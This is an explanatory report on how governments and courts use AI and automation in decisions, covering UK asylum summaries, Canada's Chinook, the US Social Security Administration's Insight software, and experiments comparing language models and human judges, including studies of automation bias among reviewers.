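In March 2026, barristers instructed by Open Rights Group argued that the department's use of the tools was probably unlawful. Their main objection, quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, is that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of indexing existing material. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) also criticises the safeguards meant to keep inaccurate text out of decisions. The barristers think that preventing applicants from correcting summaries may breach data protection law, and that the department has not followed the government's own guidance on AI. No court has yet ruled on these arguments.

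Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that the summary tool may misinterpret people whose first language is not English. An interpreter may lose the distinction between two arrests before the tool shortens the answer. The paper also objects that the search tool produces summaries of summaries, since country notes already condense longer reports. Foxglove, a campaign group, focused on the 9% of summaries that failed in the pilot. Its head of strategy told Computing, in *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, that people would not trust their lives to a chatbot with that record.

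The Home Office replies that people make the decisions. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister at the time said that caseworkers could not use the summary tool to decide a claim. This is true in that the tool does not propose an outcome, but a hurried caseworker can still rely on the summary. In October, a spokesperson repeated that the tools "cannot be used in isolation" and said that the department monitored them and would publish updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays this statement from WIRED.

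Outsiders have little information to test that reply against. The department does not specifically tell applicants when it has used AI on their claims, and it has not published the instructions that control the summaries. In June, the information regulator ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) that the department could withhold details of the pilot evaluation. WIRED reports that the borders inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but has not committed to examining the tools.

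Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools and disputes that they have made the system faster. By its count, monthly asylum decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. On these figures, saving 23 minutes on each transcript has not been enough to speed up the system as a whole. The tools did not necessarily cause the slowdown, because staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect output.

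### Visa applications in a Canadian spreadsheet

Chinook runs in Microsoft Excel and displays information from the Canadian immigration department's main case system. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department says Chinook uses no AI or advanced analytics for decisions, has no built-in decision algorithm and does not recommend outcomes. If that is right, Chinook cannot invent facts as a language model can, but an officer who relies on it can still miss information that the spreadsheet leaves out.

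A hypothetical applicant wants a work permit to open a bakery in Halifax. Her row in the spreadsheet lists her age, her savings and a brother in Canada. Her full file also includes a lease on a bakery in her home country, which her sister is running until she returns. An officer who reads only the row sees a reason for her to stay in Canada and none for her to leave. The officer refuses her application with a standard sentence saying she has not shown that she will leave when her permit expires. Because the same sentence would fit thousands of other applicants, nobody could tell from the refusal whether the officer had seen the lease.

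Standard wording has a legitimate purpose, since officers refuse many people for the same few legal reasons and similar applicants should get similar explanations. But an officer who has read the whole file may choose the same sentence as one who has not, so readers cannot tell from the wording alone whether a refusal was careful.

Zyfi, a University of Toronto critic of the system, rejected the department's account in slides from 2023. The slides describe Chinook as "DEFINITELY AI", a "reversed decision making process" and a way of refusing applicants from countries in the Global South that send many applications. Whether Chinook is AI matters less than the other two claims, because an officer can miss the lease either way. Those two claims need evidence about how officers behave.

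National refusal rates cannot isolate Chinook's effect on decisions because they also change with immigration policy and with who applies, and busy visa offices may both use Chinook more and receive weaker applications. Faster processing is as ambiguous here as it was in the JudgeGPT trial, since officers may just be reading less. A useful study would compare similar applications decided with and without Chinook, and record which documents the officers opened.

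### Whether an officer decided

The Federal Court, which reviews Canadian immigration decisions, faced the problem of missing records early, in *Ocran* (2022), a challenge to a refused study permit. The department had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets, and they were not in the official record of the case. According to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence*, a survey by an association of immigration lawyers, the judge dismissed the case on other grounds and did not decide whether the record was deficient.

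*Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023) dealt more directly with who had made the decision. An officer at the Canadian visa post in Ankara had refused a man a work permit for entrepreneurs and self-employed people because the officer doubted that the man would leave Canada when the permit expired. The man argued that Chinook was AI and that the decision rested on it. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision, although it had "input assembled by artificial intelligence". He considered the use of AI "irrelevant" because the court's task was to judge whether the decision was fair and reasonable. In a passage CILA quotes, he wrote that to hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

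Brown thus described a program as AI although the department says it is not, and commentators have read the ruling in opposite ways. BC Injury Law, a lawyer's website, concluded that AI may write a decision affecting someone's rights. HR Insider's *Is a decision maker's use of AI unfair* discusses the ruling as a case about ordinary software. The second reading is safer because the court had no evidence that a machine had composed the officer's reasons. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on generated text. Torkin Manes' *When AI starts making administrative decisions* points out that whether a tribunal may delegate part of a decision to AI remains largely unresolved.

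Like the Chubut high court's approach in the Esquel case, Brown's approach is attractive because it spares officers from having to explain every tool they used. But finding that an officer made the decision does not establish what the officer knew, since one who only glances at a row of a spreadsheet before refusing the baker also counts as having made the decision.

Later applicants have mostly failed for lack of proof. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a woman who complained that an officer had refused her and her relatives in largely the same words. The court said the family had relied on the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. It called her concerns about Chinook speculation and cited four rulings from 2023, including *Haghshenas*, which held that using Chinook is not a problem in itself.

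That is fair on the facts of her case, but the standard is hard for anyone to meet. The spreadsheet would be the best evidence of what an officer saw, but in *Ocran* the department had not kept it. Applicants also have little right to be told how an officer used Chinook. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes what they are entitled to be told under *Mehrara* (2024) as "not much at all". Payalef faced the same difficulty in Argentina.

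Applicants do better when they can point to a mistake in the reasons. In November 2026, Justice Angus Grant sent back a decision that had stripped a Hungarian man named Horvath of his refugee status (Mach 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). A member of the Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides refugee claims in Canada, had quoted a Federal Court ruling that does not exist. The invented quotation answered the central question in the case, whether criminal harassment was a serious enough crime to exclude him. Grant wrote that he would not have worried much about a missing citation for a real ruling.

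Horvath's lawyer does not think AI was involved and blames carelessness with a large amount of case law. The Board says it directs its members not to use AI in deciding cases or writing decisions. If no AI was involved, a person produced the kind of fabrication that readers now associate with chatbots, and Grant could correct it without knowing its source. The baker's refusal contains no false statement for a judge to find, so to challenge it she would have to show that the officer ignored the lease.

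The Board's rule does not cover the immigration department's visa officers, and it is not publicly clear whether the department has since added generative AI to Chinook. If it did, a model could replace the standard sentence with a paragraph that mentions the bakery, the savings and the brother. The baker would get a fuller explanation, but it would give less reason to suspect that the officer had never opened her file.

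## Disability decisions at the US Social Security Administration

The Canadian baker could not tell from a standard refusal whether the officer had read her lease. The US Social Security Administration, which pays benefits to people too ill or injured to work, had a similar problem long before generative AI. Its judges sign decisions that other staff write from templates, and the agency has spent years trying to find out how good those decisions are. Since 2017 its staff have used software called Insight to check human-written drafts.

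### From the hearing to the signature

A claim starts with a state office. If that office refuses it twice, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who considers the whole case afresh and can take new evidence. A claimant who loses there can appeal to the agency's Appeals Council, and then to a federal court.

The judge must answer five questions in order. Is the claimant already earning a substantial wage? Is the impairment severe and long-lasting? Does it match one of about 200 listed conditions, in which case the claim succeeds at once? If not, can the claimant still do their old job? If they can't, can they do any other job that exists in significant numbers? The last two answers depend on the claimant's "residual functional capacity", which is what they can still do despite the impairment.

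A judge deciding a disability claim reads the claimant's medical records, questions the claimant and perhaps asks an expert what jobs someone with the claimant's limits could do. The judge then writes instructions for a decision writer, a member of the agency's staff who drafts the decision and returns it for the judge's review. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares this process to an assembly line, because each person works on the document alone. A decision writer may have only the file and the instructions, without the weeks of discussion that a law clerk may have with a judge.

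This is outcome-first drafting, and the judge can compare the draft with the instructions without reopening the medical records. Under an agency bulletin of August 2025, *Administrative Law Judge Unavailable to Issue Decision*, someone else can make that comparison. If a judge is absent and has agreed in writing, the office's chief judge may sign that judge's dismissals and fully favourable decisions. The chief judge should check that the draft follows the absent judge's instructions and then click "OK" in a pop-up window. The bulletin does not mention checking the file. The arrangement is a reasonable way to spare a successful claimant a delay, and it leaves refusals on the merits with the judge who heard the case. The bulletin had a retention date of February 2026, so the rule may have changed since.

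### Two cases a day

Hearing offices finished 348,237 cases in the ten months to July 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026). In July, available judges each finished an average of slightly more than two cases per working day. That leaves just under four hours of a judge's time for each case, including the reading, the hearing, the instructions and the review of the draft. Some of these cases were dismissals, which take less time, so a contested case probably gets more.

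The number of waiting cases still rose by 30% over those ten months, to 362,272, while the number of judges on duty fell from 990 in October to 922 in July. Claimants waited an average of 267 days. The Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports that judges now complete nearly 20% more cases per day than a year earlier.

Most of the people who work on Social Security hearings are not judges. The Social Security Administration completed 395,000 hearings in the 2025 financial year, or 83 for each year of staff time. That implies the equivalent of about 4,760 full-time workers, or nearly five for every judge, including the judge.

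Appeals give a rough idea of how many flawed decisions get through. In recent years, the Appeals Council has returned fewer than a fifth of the decisions that claimants bring to it. Federal judges return a much larger share. In a 2016 study for a government advisory body, law professors Jonah Gelbach and David Marcus found that claimants won about 45% of these lawsuits, usually getting a new hearing. That rate can't be applied to all decisions, because few cases reach a court and lawyers choose the ones they expect to win. But each decision that claimants successfully challenged in court had already passed review by the judge who signed it and by the Appeals Council.

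Glaze and colleagues point out that return rates can also depend on who is reviewing, and a sample chart in their chapter shows federal courts differing in the reasons they give for sending cases back. Claimants have no reason to appeal when they win, so these rates are almost no help in identifying mistaken approvals.

### Eric Conn's clients

David Daugherty, a judge in the agency's hearing office in Huntington, West Virginia, took money for approving disability claims from 2004 to 2011. The money came from Eric Conn, a lawyer in eastern Kentucky who represented the claimants. Daugherty assigned Conn's pending cases to himself. Each month he told Conn's office which cases he would decide next and whether he needed evidence of a physical or a mental condition. Conn got the evidence from doctors, some of whom signed forms that his office had already filled in. Daugherty then granted benefits,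 often without a hearing. When he pleaded guilty in 2017, he admitted taking more than $609,000 in cash from Conn for deciding about 3,100 cases.

Neither form of review would have reliably caught this in a single case, because the decision followed the usual steps and the file contained a medical form that supported it. A reviewer would have had to compare many of Conn's files to notice how alike the forms were.

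Two employees of the Huntington office, Sarah Carver and Jennifer Griffith, noticed that Daugherty was taking Conn's cases out of turn, and they complained to managers for years. The office's chief judge later pleaded guilty to conspiring to retaliate against an informant. The public learned of the approvals in May 2011, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Daugherty had decided 1,284 cases in one financial year and refused benefits in only four. At this year's pace, an average judge would decide about 480 cases in a year. A Senate committee investigated and published its findings in 2013.

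Because Daugherty was corrupt, his case is better evidence about supervision than about how carefully honest, overworked judges read. The agency's routine checks did not stop him from signing thousands of decisions without weighing the evidence, although his output alone should have raised questions. Some of his claimants were genuinely ill. The agency later reopened more than 1,700 of Conn's cases, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that it had treated claimants unfairly by throwing out suspect medical reports without letting the claimants respond.

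The SSA Office of the Inspector General has since examined how far the agency expanded its oversight of hearings, in *Agency Actions After the Huntington Fraud Scheme*. A congressman had also asked the office to identify judges who issued 700 or more decisions, and it responded in its *Congressional Response Report* (2014). In 2025 it was still studying why some judges approve so many more claims than others, in *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates*. Statistics on judges' decision counts and approval rates would quickly reveal another judge like Daugherty, but not one who signs drafts unread while approving an average share of an average number of claims.

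### How Insight reads a draft

The Appeals Council's analysts used to describe possible errors in free-form notes, which were hard to compare, so the council's members mapped the agency's rules as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision and built an electronic form around it. The form recorded why the council sent each case back. The staff analysed these records and found that nearly all errors were inadvertent. Judges and decision writers had learned shortcuts that skipped part of the required analysis but usually still produced an acceptable decision.

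Kurt Glaze, an agency lawyer with an interest in computer science, proposed the Insight software in 2015. The agency's templates put the same findings in the same order in every decision, which gave him and his colleagues an advantage that developers of most legal software lack. Lawyers labelled past decisions to train the software. Some appeals staff began using Insight voluntarily in early 2017. The rest of the appeals level got it late that year, and the hearing offices followed in late 2018.

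After finishing a draft, a decision writer can run the Insight software on it. Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text and retrieves facts about the claimant from the agency's case system. It then compares the two, using fixed rules and statistical models to look for roughly 30 kinds of problem. The writer sees a list of alerts and decides what to do about each. Insight does not propose corrections, and it displays a reminder that an alert is only a starting point. Appeals analysts run the same software on decisions that judges have already issued, before recommending whether to uphold them or send them back, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019).

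The draft decision on the warehouse worker's claim could contain several errors. Under the agency's published rules, the finding depends on a combination of the claimant's age, education, work history and physical limits. If she finished high school, has done only unskilled work and can now lift no more than 20 pounds, the rules require a finding of "not disabled" at 54 and "disabled" at 55.

| Flaw in the draft | What a checker needs in order to find it | Can software like Insight find it? |
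|---|---|---|
| One finding limits her to lifting 20 pounds, another to 50 | The draft | Yes |
| Nothing on whether she can go back to the warehouse | The draft and the five questions | Yes |
| The draft applies the rule for a 54-year-old, but she has turned 55 | The draft and her date of birth | Yes |
| No mention of a surgeon's note that she must lie down twice a day | The medical records | No |

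Glaze and colleagues give the age check as a real example. It is useful because a judge reading the draft for sense could easily miss a birthday that changes the result. The surgeon's note could change the result too, since few employers would accept a worker who has to lie down twice a day. But Insight, as they describe it, works from the text of the decision and the data in the case system, so it can't check the decision against the note if neither mentions it. They acknowledge the general problem, writing that such tools can match people only if they have the same information.

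### The evidence on its effect

According to the agency's internal studies, staff who used Insight fixed more quality problems while drafting, recognised more of them on appeal and processed cases more efficiently. Insight did not slow work down in its first voluntary release, as some had feared it would. A large majority of users who answered a survey found its alerts accurate and easy to understand.

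These results are encouraging, but staff who volunteer to try checking software may already be more careful than their colleagues. A writer who sees an alert about a missing finding will also probably add it, so a rise in corrected problems is close to what the software is designed to produce. That rise does not show whether writers also caught errors outside the 30 or so types it flags, or whether courts sent back fewer decisions.

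Glaze and colleagues concede that formal evaluations of Insight's effect on accuracy and return rates "have been limited", but they conclude that its release has "proven" that AI working with staff can perform significantly better than people alone. The concession is safer to rely on than the conclusion, because two of the four authors have a stake in Insight. Glaze created it, and Gerald Ray was a senior official in the office that developed it. Their involvement also makes their account of how it was built valuable.

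The agency has also counted Insight among its safeguards after cutting back a human one. From 2014 its regional offices ran nationwide "in-line" quality reviews, but the agency suspended them in February 2017, citing other critical work. Social Security News (2020), a blog about the agency, quotes the watchdog's account of this, which lists Insight and updated decision templates as newer quality measures. The agency called the suspension temporary and did not present Insight as a replacement. Still, the templates and Insight help check that a decision has the right parts, while a human reviewer can also judge whether the evidence supports them.

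In one of its earlier projects, the office took unusual care to avoid anchoring. Its staff trained a simple statistical model to estimate which pending claims were likely to succeed, so that those claimants could get an answer sooner. The model overestimated approvals, marking about 10% of cases as likely to be approved when the usual rate of full approval was 2.5 to 3%. But the office used the estimates only to reorder the queue and never showed them to the people deciding the cases. A wrong estimate could therefore delay other claimants but could not influence anyone's decision. The British asylum summaries, by contrast, go straight to the official who decides.

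### What the agency uses now

In its January 2024 AI inventory, the Social Security Administration (2024) still described Insight as software that alerts hearing and appeals staff to possible problems before a case moves on. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, the government's 2025 inventory lists 33 AI systems at the agency, including nine labeled "high-impact", which must be tested and monitored. The total does not show how many systems are involved in hearing decisions.

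In March 2025 the Social Security Administration was finishing the rollout of a recording system that uses generative AI to transcribe hearings, according to its announcement *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025). This can slightly weaken file review, because later reviewers rely partly on the transcript. If the software turns "I can't sit for an hour" into "I can sit for an hour", a draft that quotes the transcript will match the file and still be wrong. A reviewer could catch the error by listening to the recording, but might not think to do so.

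A month later the agency gave employees a general chatbot for writing, summarising and research. An internal email quoted in Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025) says the chatbot will improve efficiency, and the agency has said it wants technology to make up for job cuts. In May 2026 the agency was adding a second chatbot to help employees look up policy while they serve the public, according to Social Security News' *National Hearing Centers To Close* (2026). Neither announcement shows that decision writers use a chatbot to draft decisions. But a writer could do most of the drafting by giving a general chatbot the judge's instructions and a template, and the rise in cases per judge gives the agency a reason to allow this.

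### Checking a draft and writing one

A tool like Insight checks a draft after a person has read the records and written the reasons. The writer knows the case and can dismiss false alarms, and any error the tool misses would have been in the draft without it. With a drafting tool, the person has to find the software's mistakes instead, perhaps without having read the records.

Checking tools such as Insight may cause automation bias. A writer who gets no alerts may take this as approval and send the draft on sooner than before, and the judge may do the same. Errors that Insight cannot find would then be more likely to remain in the decision. The agency's studies, as reported, did not measure this effect.

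The argument for letting AI write the drafts is mainly that it could save time. Using AI only to check drafts prevents some rework, but staff still have to write them. Applicants suffer while they wait, and Glaze and colleagues cite a government report that nearly 110,000 died between 2008 and 2019 before getting a final decision. A drafting tool that let writers finish more decisions could shorten the wait if writing causes the delay, but it would help much less if the cause is a shortage of judges to hold hearings.

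If a language model wrote the draft and Insight checked it, a clean report from Insight would be weaker evidence of a careful decision than it is now. The agency built Insight to catch mistakes human writers make, such as contradicting themselves or forgetting a step. A current model working from a template would make few of these mistakes, so its drafts would set off fewer alerts. They could still leave out the surgeon's note, and a draft could pass Insight's checks without anyone knowing the case.

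A checker that also read the medical records could look for the surgeon's note. The agency already has a tool for analysing those records, and the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a federally funded project to improve it and to flag possible problems in the reasons for decisions. But finding what a draft omits is harder than finding a contradiction. If a file has 900 pages and a good decision cites 40 of them, a checker that reports the other 860 is useless. It has to choose the few that might change the result, and like any relevance ranking, it can choose badly. Even so, a writer shown the ten passages that least fit a finished draft would have a fair chance of finding the note in time for the judge to act on it.

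## Experiments on what human review adds

Experiments outside the Social Security Administration come closer to measuring whether people check less carefully when software helps them, though the participants were mostly law students or paid volunteers. Researchers have also tested how well AI models decide cases alone, and whether the public accepts decisions people make with a machine's help.

A good result on one of these questions doesn't imply a good result on the others. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the risk scores that American courts use for bail and sentencing, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why. A score can predict reoffending fairly well without doing better than a judge. It can also do better than the judge but have no effect because the judge ignores it. Their review leaves out public trust, which can rise or fall without any change in the decisions.

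### AI models in the judge's place

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. A military commander was appealing his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his support specifically at the crimes. Some judges received a precedent that did not require this proof, which supported the conviction, and others received one that did, which supported reversal. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant's conduct. In one version he regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in the other he mocked the tribunal.

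Posner and Saran ran the model 25 times on each of the four combinations. The differences they report imply that each group upheld the conviction at about these rates:

| | Precedent supports the conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | 65% | 86% |
| 91 law students, in a follow-up experiment | 92% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, 100 runs | 98% | 76% |

The judges tended to do the opposite of what the precedent suggested, but there were so few judges that this may be chance. They upheld the conviction significantly more often when the defendant had mocked the tribunal. The defendant's character did not significantly affect the decisions of the students or GPT-4o.

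Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly. That conclusion is generous, since the model still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them. They suspect that the model leans towards upholding convictions, perhaps because appeal courts usually do. The model was also less stable than one would expect from its averages. When they repeated the 100 runs later with the same settings, 24 came out differently.

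The trial judgments were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries of them. Some newer models could take the full documents, and the defendant's character did affect the result in four of eight tests with those models, once in the opposite direction from the judges. The summaries probably don't explain this difference between the models. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle details about the defendant, but they also say those details were in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o received in full.

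None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. An appeal court that examined only those reasons, as Chubut's high court requires, could not have seen what had influenced them. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, the defendant's character did affect its answers, but its reasons didn't mention him either. The judges had only an hour, and three of the 31 voted to reverse after writing reasons for upholding the conviction. Reviewing the draft alone would catch that mistake, which GPT-4o did not make.

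War crimes appeals are unusual, so in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment by Klerman and Spamann on a more ordinary dispute. A woman badly injured in a car accident had sued the driver, who was her friend. Kansas law capped her damages for pain and similar harm at $250,000, while Nebraska law gave her the full $750,000. The 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. Some sat in an imaginary Wyoming court, which had to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. For South Dakota, the researchers treated the law of the state where both friends lived as the correct answer.

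GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Two less capable models scored 50%. One of them, GPT-4.1, chose the friends' home state every time, which was correct in every South Dakota case but in none of the Wyoming cases. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors.

These figures probably overstate the gap between GPT-5 and the judges. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test allows only one answer. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the woman's medical treatment had all taken place there, and Posner and Saran consider that a defensible use of discretion. Wyoming's rule is clear, and judges followed it about 77% of the time, according to an estimate from the published figures that weights each version of the case equally. The estimate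 is rough because each version had fewer than eight judges on average.

### Rule-following and good judging

Only 31% of the judges applied the damages cap, although 46% should have under the researchers' reading of the law. The judges avoided the cap more under South Dakota's flexible test than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran think many judges wanted the woman to receive full compensation after reading a gruesome account of her injuries.

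Legal realism, one view of law, holds that this is part of a judge's job. No legislature can foresee every case, so judges soften rules that would produce an unjust result, and the public accepts the law partly because they do. Some of the judges were uneasy about the cap and avoided it. In 2019, a year or two after they took part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it interfered with the right to a jury trial.

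Posner makes the same point by citing the law students, whose decisions in the war crimes case resembled GPT-4o's. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He reasons that if experienced judges are better than students, they are also better than a model that decides like a student. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because the experiment did not test handling witnesses or assessing evidence, in which students lack experience, and a beginner can be right about what a precedent requires.

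The opposing view, formalism, is that judges should apply the law as it stands and leave changes to legislatures or higher courts. In the car case, the driver would have had to pay about half of the $750,000, so a judge who stretched the law to compensate the driver's friend would have done it largely with the driver's money. In the war crimes case, it is hard to see why remorse after the war should decide what the prosecution had to prove. Judges who are swayed by such facts also make rulings harder to predict and treatment less consistent from one defendant to the next.

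Formalism is the better approach where the rule is clear, because a judge who thinks the rule unjust can apply it and say so, and an appeal court or legislature can then act. Under a flexible test like South Dakota's, perfect agreement with the researchers' answer is weaker evidence of good judging, because a model that gives the same answer in every run may be missing considerations the test was meant to allow.

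Models do not ignore every irrelevant fact, either. In a small test of five models, Sierra Liu's *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that all five awarded higher damages against a prestigious company than against an ordinary one on the same facts. Some legal writers nevertheless consider language models "good enough" to help judges interpret legal texts in real cases. The law review article *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that the models are not yet fit for chambers. GPT-5's results support the optimists only on the task of applying law to facts that somebody else has already settled. Both experiments supplied those facts, so no model had to search a case file for evidence such as a delivery receipt.

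### Risk scores that judges set aside

Judges have worked with risk scores for much longer than with language models. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, combines nine factors into scores that estimate, among other things, whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA. An AUC of 0.70 means that when one defendant will be arrested again and another won't, the tool gives the first a higher score 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

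Between 2017 and 2019, Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of the PSA, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received the scores in some cases and decided others without them. According to the preliminary results summarised in *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), the scores had little effect on the judge's decisions overall and did not change the influence of race, though they tended to widen existing differences between men and women. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who put the number of cases at 1,891, describe the result as null and see no sign that the judge relied too much on the scores.

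Other courts had mixed results. In a 2018 trial in Polk County, Iowa, judges who received the scores made lenient decisions and very strict ones more often, without any matching change in reoffending. In Virginia, judges departed from the scores to be more lenient to young defendants and less lenient to Black defendants, and the overall rate of imprisonment did not fall. In Travis County, Texas, fewer people were held before trial, as intended. An older study cited by Nielsen and colleagues estimated that about half of the practitioners required to use such tools complied only formally, often making decisions that didn't fit the score.

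These effects are modest compared with the software's estimated potential. Posner and Saran cite a study of New York bail decisions which estimated that replacing the judges' decisions with a model's predictions could cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. In practice, a judge makes the final decision and may depart from the prediction because of something the model does not know, such as a threat the defendant made in court, or because of the defendant's manner or the judge's own tiredness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little evidence on when overriding a score improves a decision.

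The best field evidence on judges suggests that they use software too little. This seems to contradict the worry about automation bias, but none of these trials tested a draft. Ignoring a risk score takes no extra work, whereas a judge who ignores a finished draft has to write another one. Judges could therefore set scores aside and still rely heavily on drafts.

### Highlights and summaries

Nielsen and colleagues tested what kind of help suits people who read legal documents. They gave 206 law students complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and asked them to find particular passages and judge the quality of each complaint. Some students received a one-sentence AI summary, some received AI highlighting, some received both, and some received neither.

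Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30% without lowering quality on any measure. The summaries changed neither speed nor quality. Students who had both were faster than those without help but slower than those with highlighting alone, perhaps because the summary gave them more to read.

Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software, and a one-sentence summary is much shorter than the asylum summaries the Home Office uses. The result is still useful for designing tools. Highlighting speeds up the reading of the original text, so a reader may still notice an important sentence that the software did not mark, which is impossible for someone who reads only a summary. But readers may also skip whatever is unmarked, and in an earlier study two legal employees said that highlighting increased their trust in the AI's summaries.

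### Law students and debt cases in Los Angeles

The closest test of human review so far comes from the Los Angeles court that is also trying out Learned Hand. When a company that bought a debt sues and the defendant doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which it wins without a hearing if its papers meet the legal requirements. Defendants respond in 6% of the court's debt cases, so usually nobody outside the court checks the company's claim. The court receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each file, which typically has 55 pages.

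Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first checked how well this system worked. In 188 cases the court had granted, they found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim filed too late, 10% asked for too much money, and 32% had errors the company should have corrected first. A case could fall into more than one group. Ninety-two of the cases came from a random sample of requests, and the court had refused none of them, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

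The researchers then built an assistant that checks each request against seven requirements. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, copies out quotations and confirms that they appear in the file before recommending whether to find the requirement met. Each quotation links to its page. Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, either with or without the assistant. Both groups had ten minutes per case and used the same checklist.

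Students judged an average of 88% of the requirements correctly without the assistant and 94% with it. They also took about a quarter less time per requirement when they used it. The assistant's recommendations were about 93% accurate, so most of the improvement came from the assistant, and the students using it added about one percentage point. They did slightly better than the assistant alone on six requirements and slightly worse on the seventh. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the students' advantage over the assistant alone could be due to chance.

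Average accuracy hides what matters most to the person being sued, which is whether the reviewer catches a bad claim. The rates they report imply these counts:

| Defect in the company's request | Reviews with the defect | Caught without the assistant | Caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Should have reduced the sum | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Needed correcting first | 44 | 38 | 39 |

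The large gain is in catching excessive sums. Differences of one case in the other rows mean little. The assistant also reduced false alarms. In reviews where no defect was serious enough to prevent judgment, students wrongly saw one 18% of the time when working alone and 9% of the time with the assistant.

One rule of the experiment may have helped the students who used the assistant. When a student ran out of time, the website marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, so slower reviewers missed any defects they had not reached. But real research attorneys also run out of time, and they have less time than the students did.

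The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right. Despite this automation bias, the assistant improved the students' work overall. That could change over months of use if reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct recommendations stop opening the links. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

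The checklist also contributed to the result. A missing document is hard to notice in a persuasive draft, but easy to notice when the reviewer has to enter its page number on a form. A checklist works for debt claims because the law lists what a company must prove, but no standard list would include the tenant's delivery receipt.

### Reviewers who see a wrong answer

For drafts, the effect of the AI's errors matters more than its average performance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people labelled items with different kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than people without help. If 80% of people would have got an item right without help, the estimate implies that only about 65% would do so after seeing a wrong verdict with its supporting reasons. People who saw other kinds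 of help but no verdict also did slightly worse when the AI was wrong, but the difference could be due to chance.

A draft judgment contains a verdict, selected evidence and reasons for both, so this finding is discouraging for judges who read the draft first. The participants were not judges, however, and had no legal duty to get the answer right. Professional training might reduce the effect.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Reviewing a case file is extra work of this kind. The report adds that automation bias varies with the task, the design of the tool and how accountable people are for the result. Officials who sign decisions are accountable for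 them, which may make them more careful, but the experiment does not show how much more.

Research on anchoring has used real judges. Besides the study of 167 magistrate judges that Dominguez Braswell cites, Liu mentions an experiment in which rolls of rigged dice affected criminal sentences on identical facts. A reasoned draft, unlike dice, carries information about the case, so it may deserve some influence. A useful study would have to separate judges who follow a draft because it is right from those who follow it because they read it first.

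Planting errors in AI drafts would help to separate the two. Mehmood and colleagues could have done this in their courses for Pakistani judges. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tried it with judges or other officials.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) reports a planted-error test in which AI models play the judges. Eight models wrote rulings from material that included an error by one side's lawyer. The error carried over into only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), but the paper acknowledges that the models may have remembered the real case from their training instead of checking the record. They pointed out the error in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when their instructions said they had a duty to correct errors.

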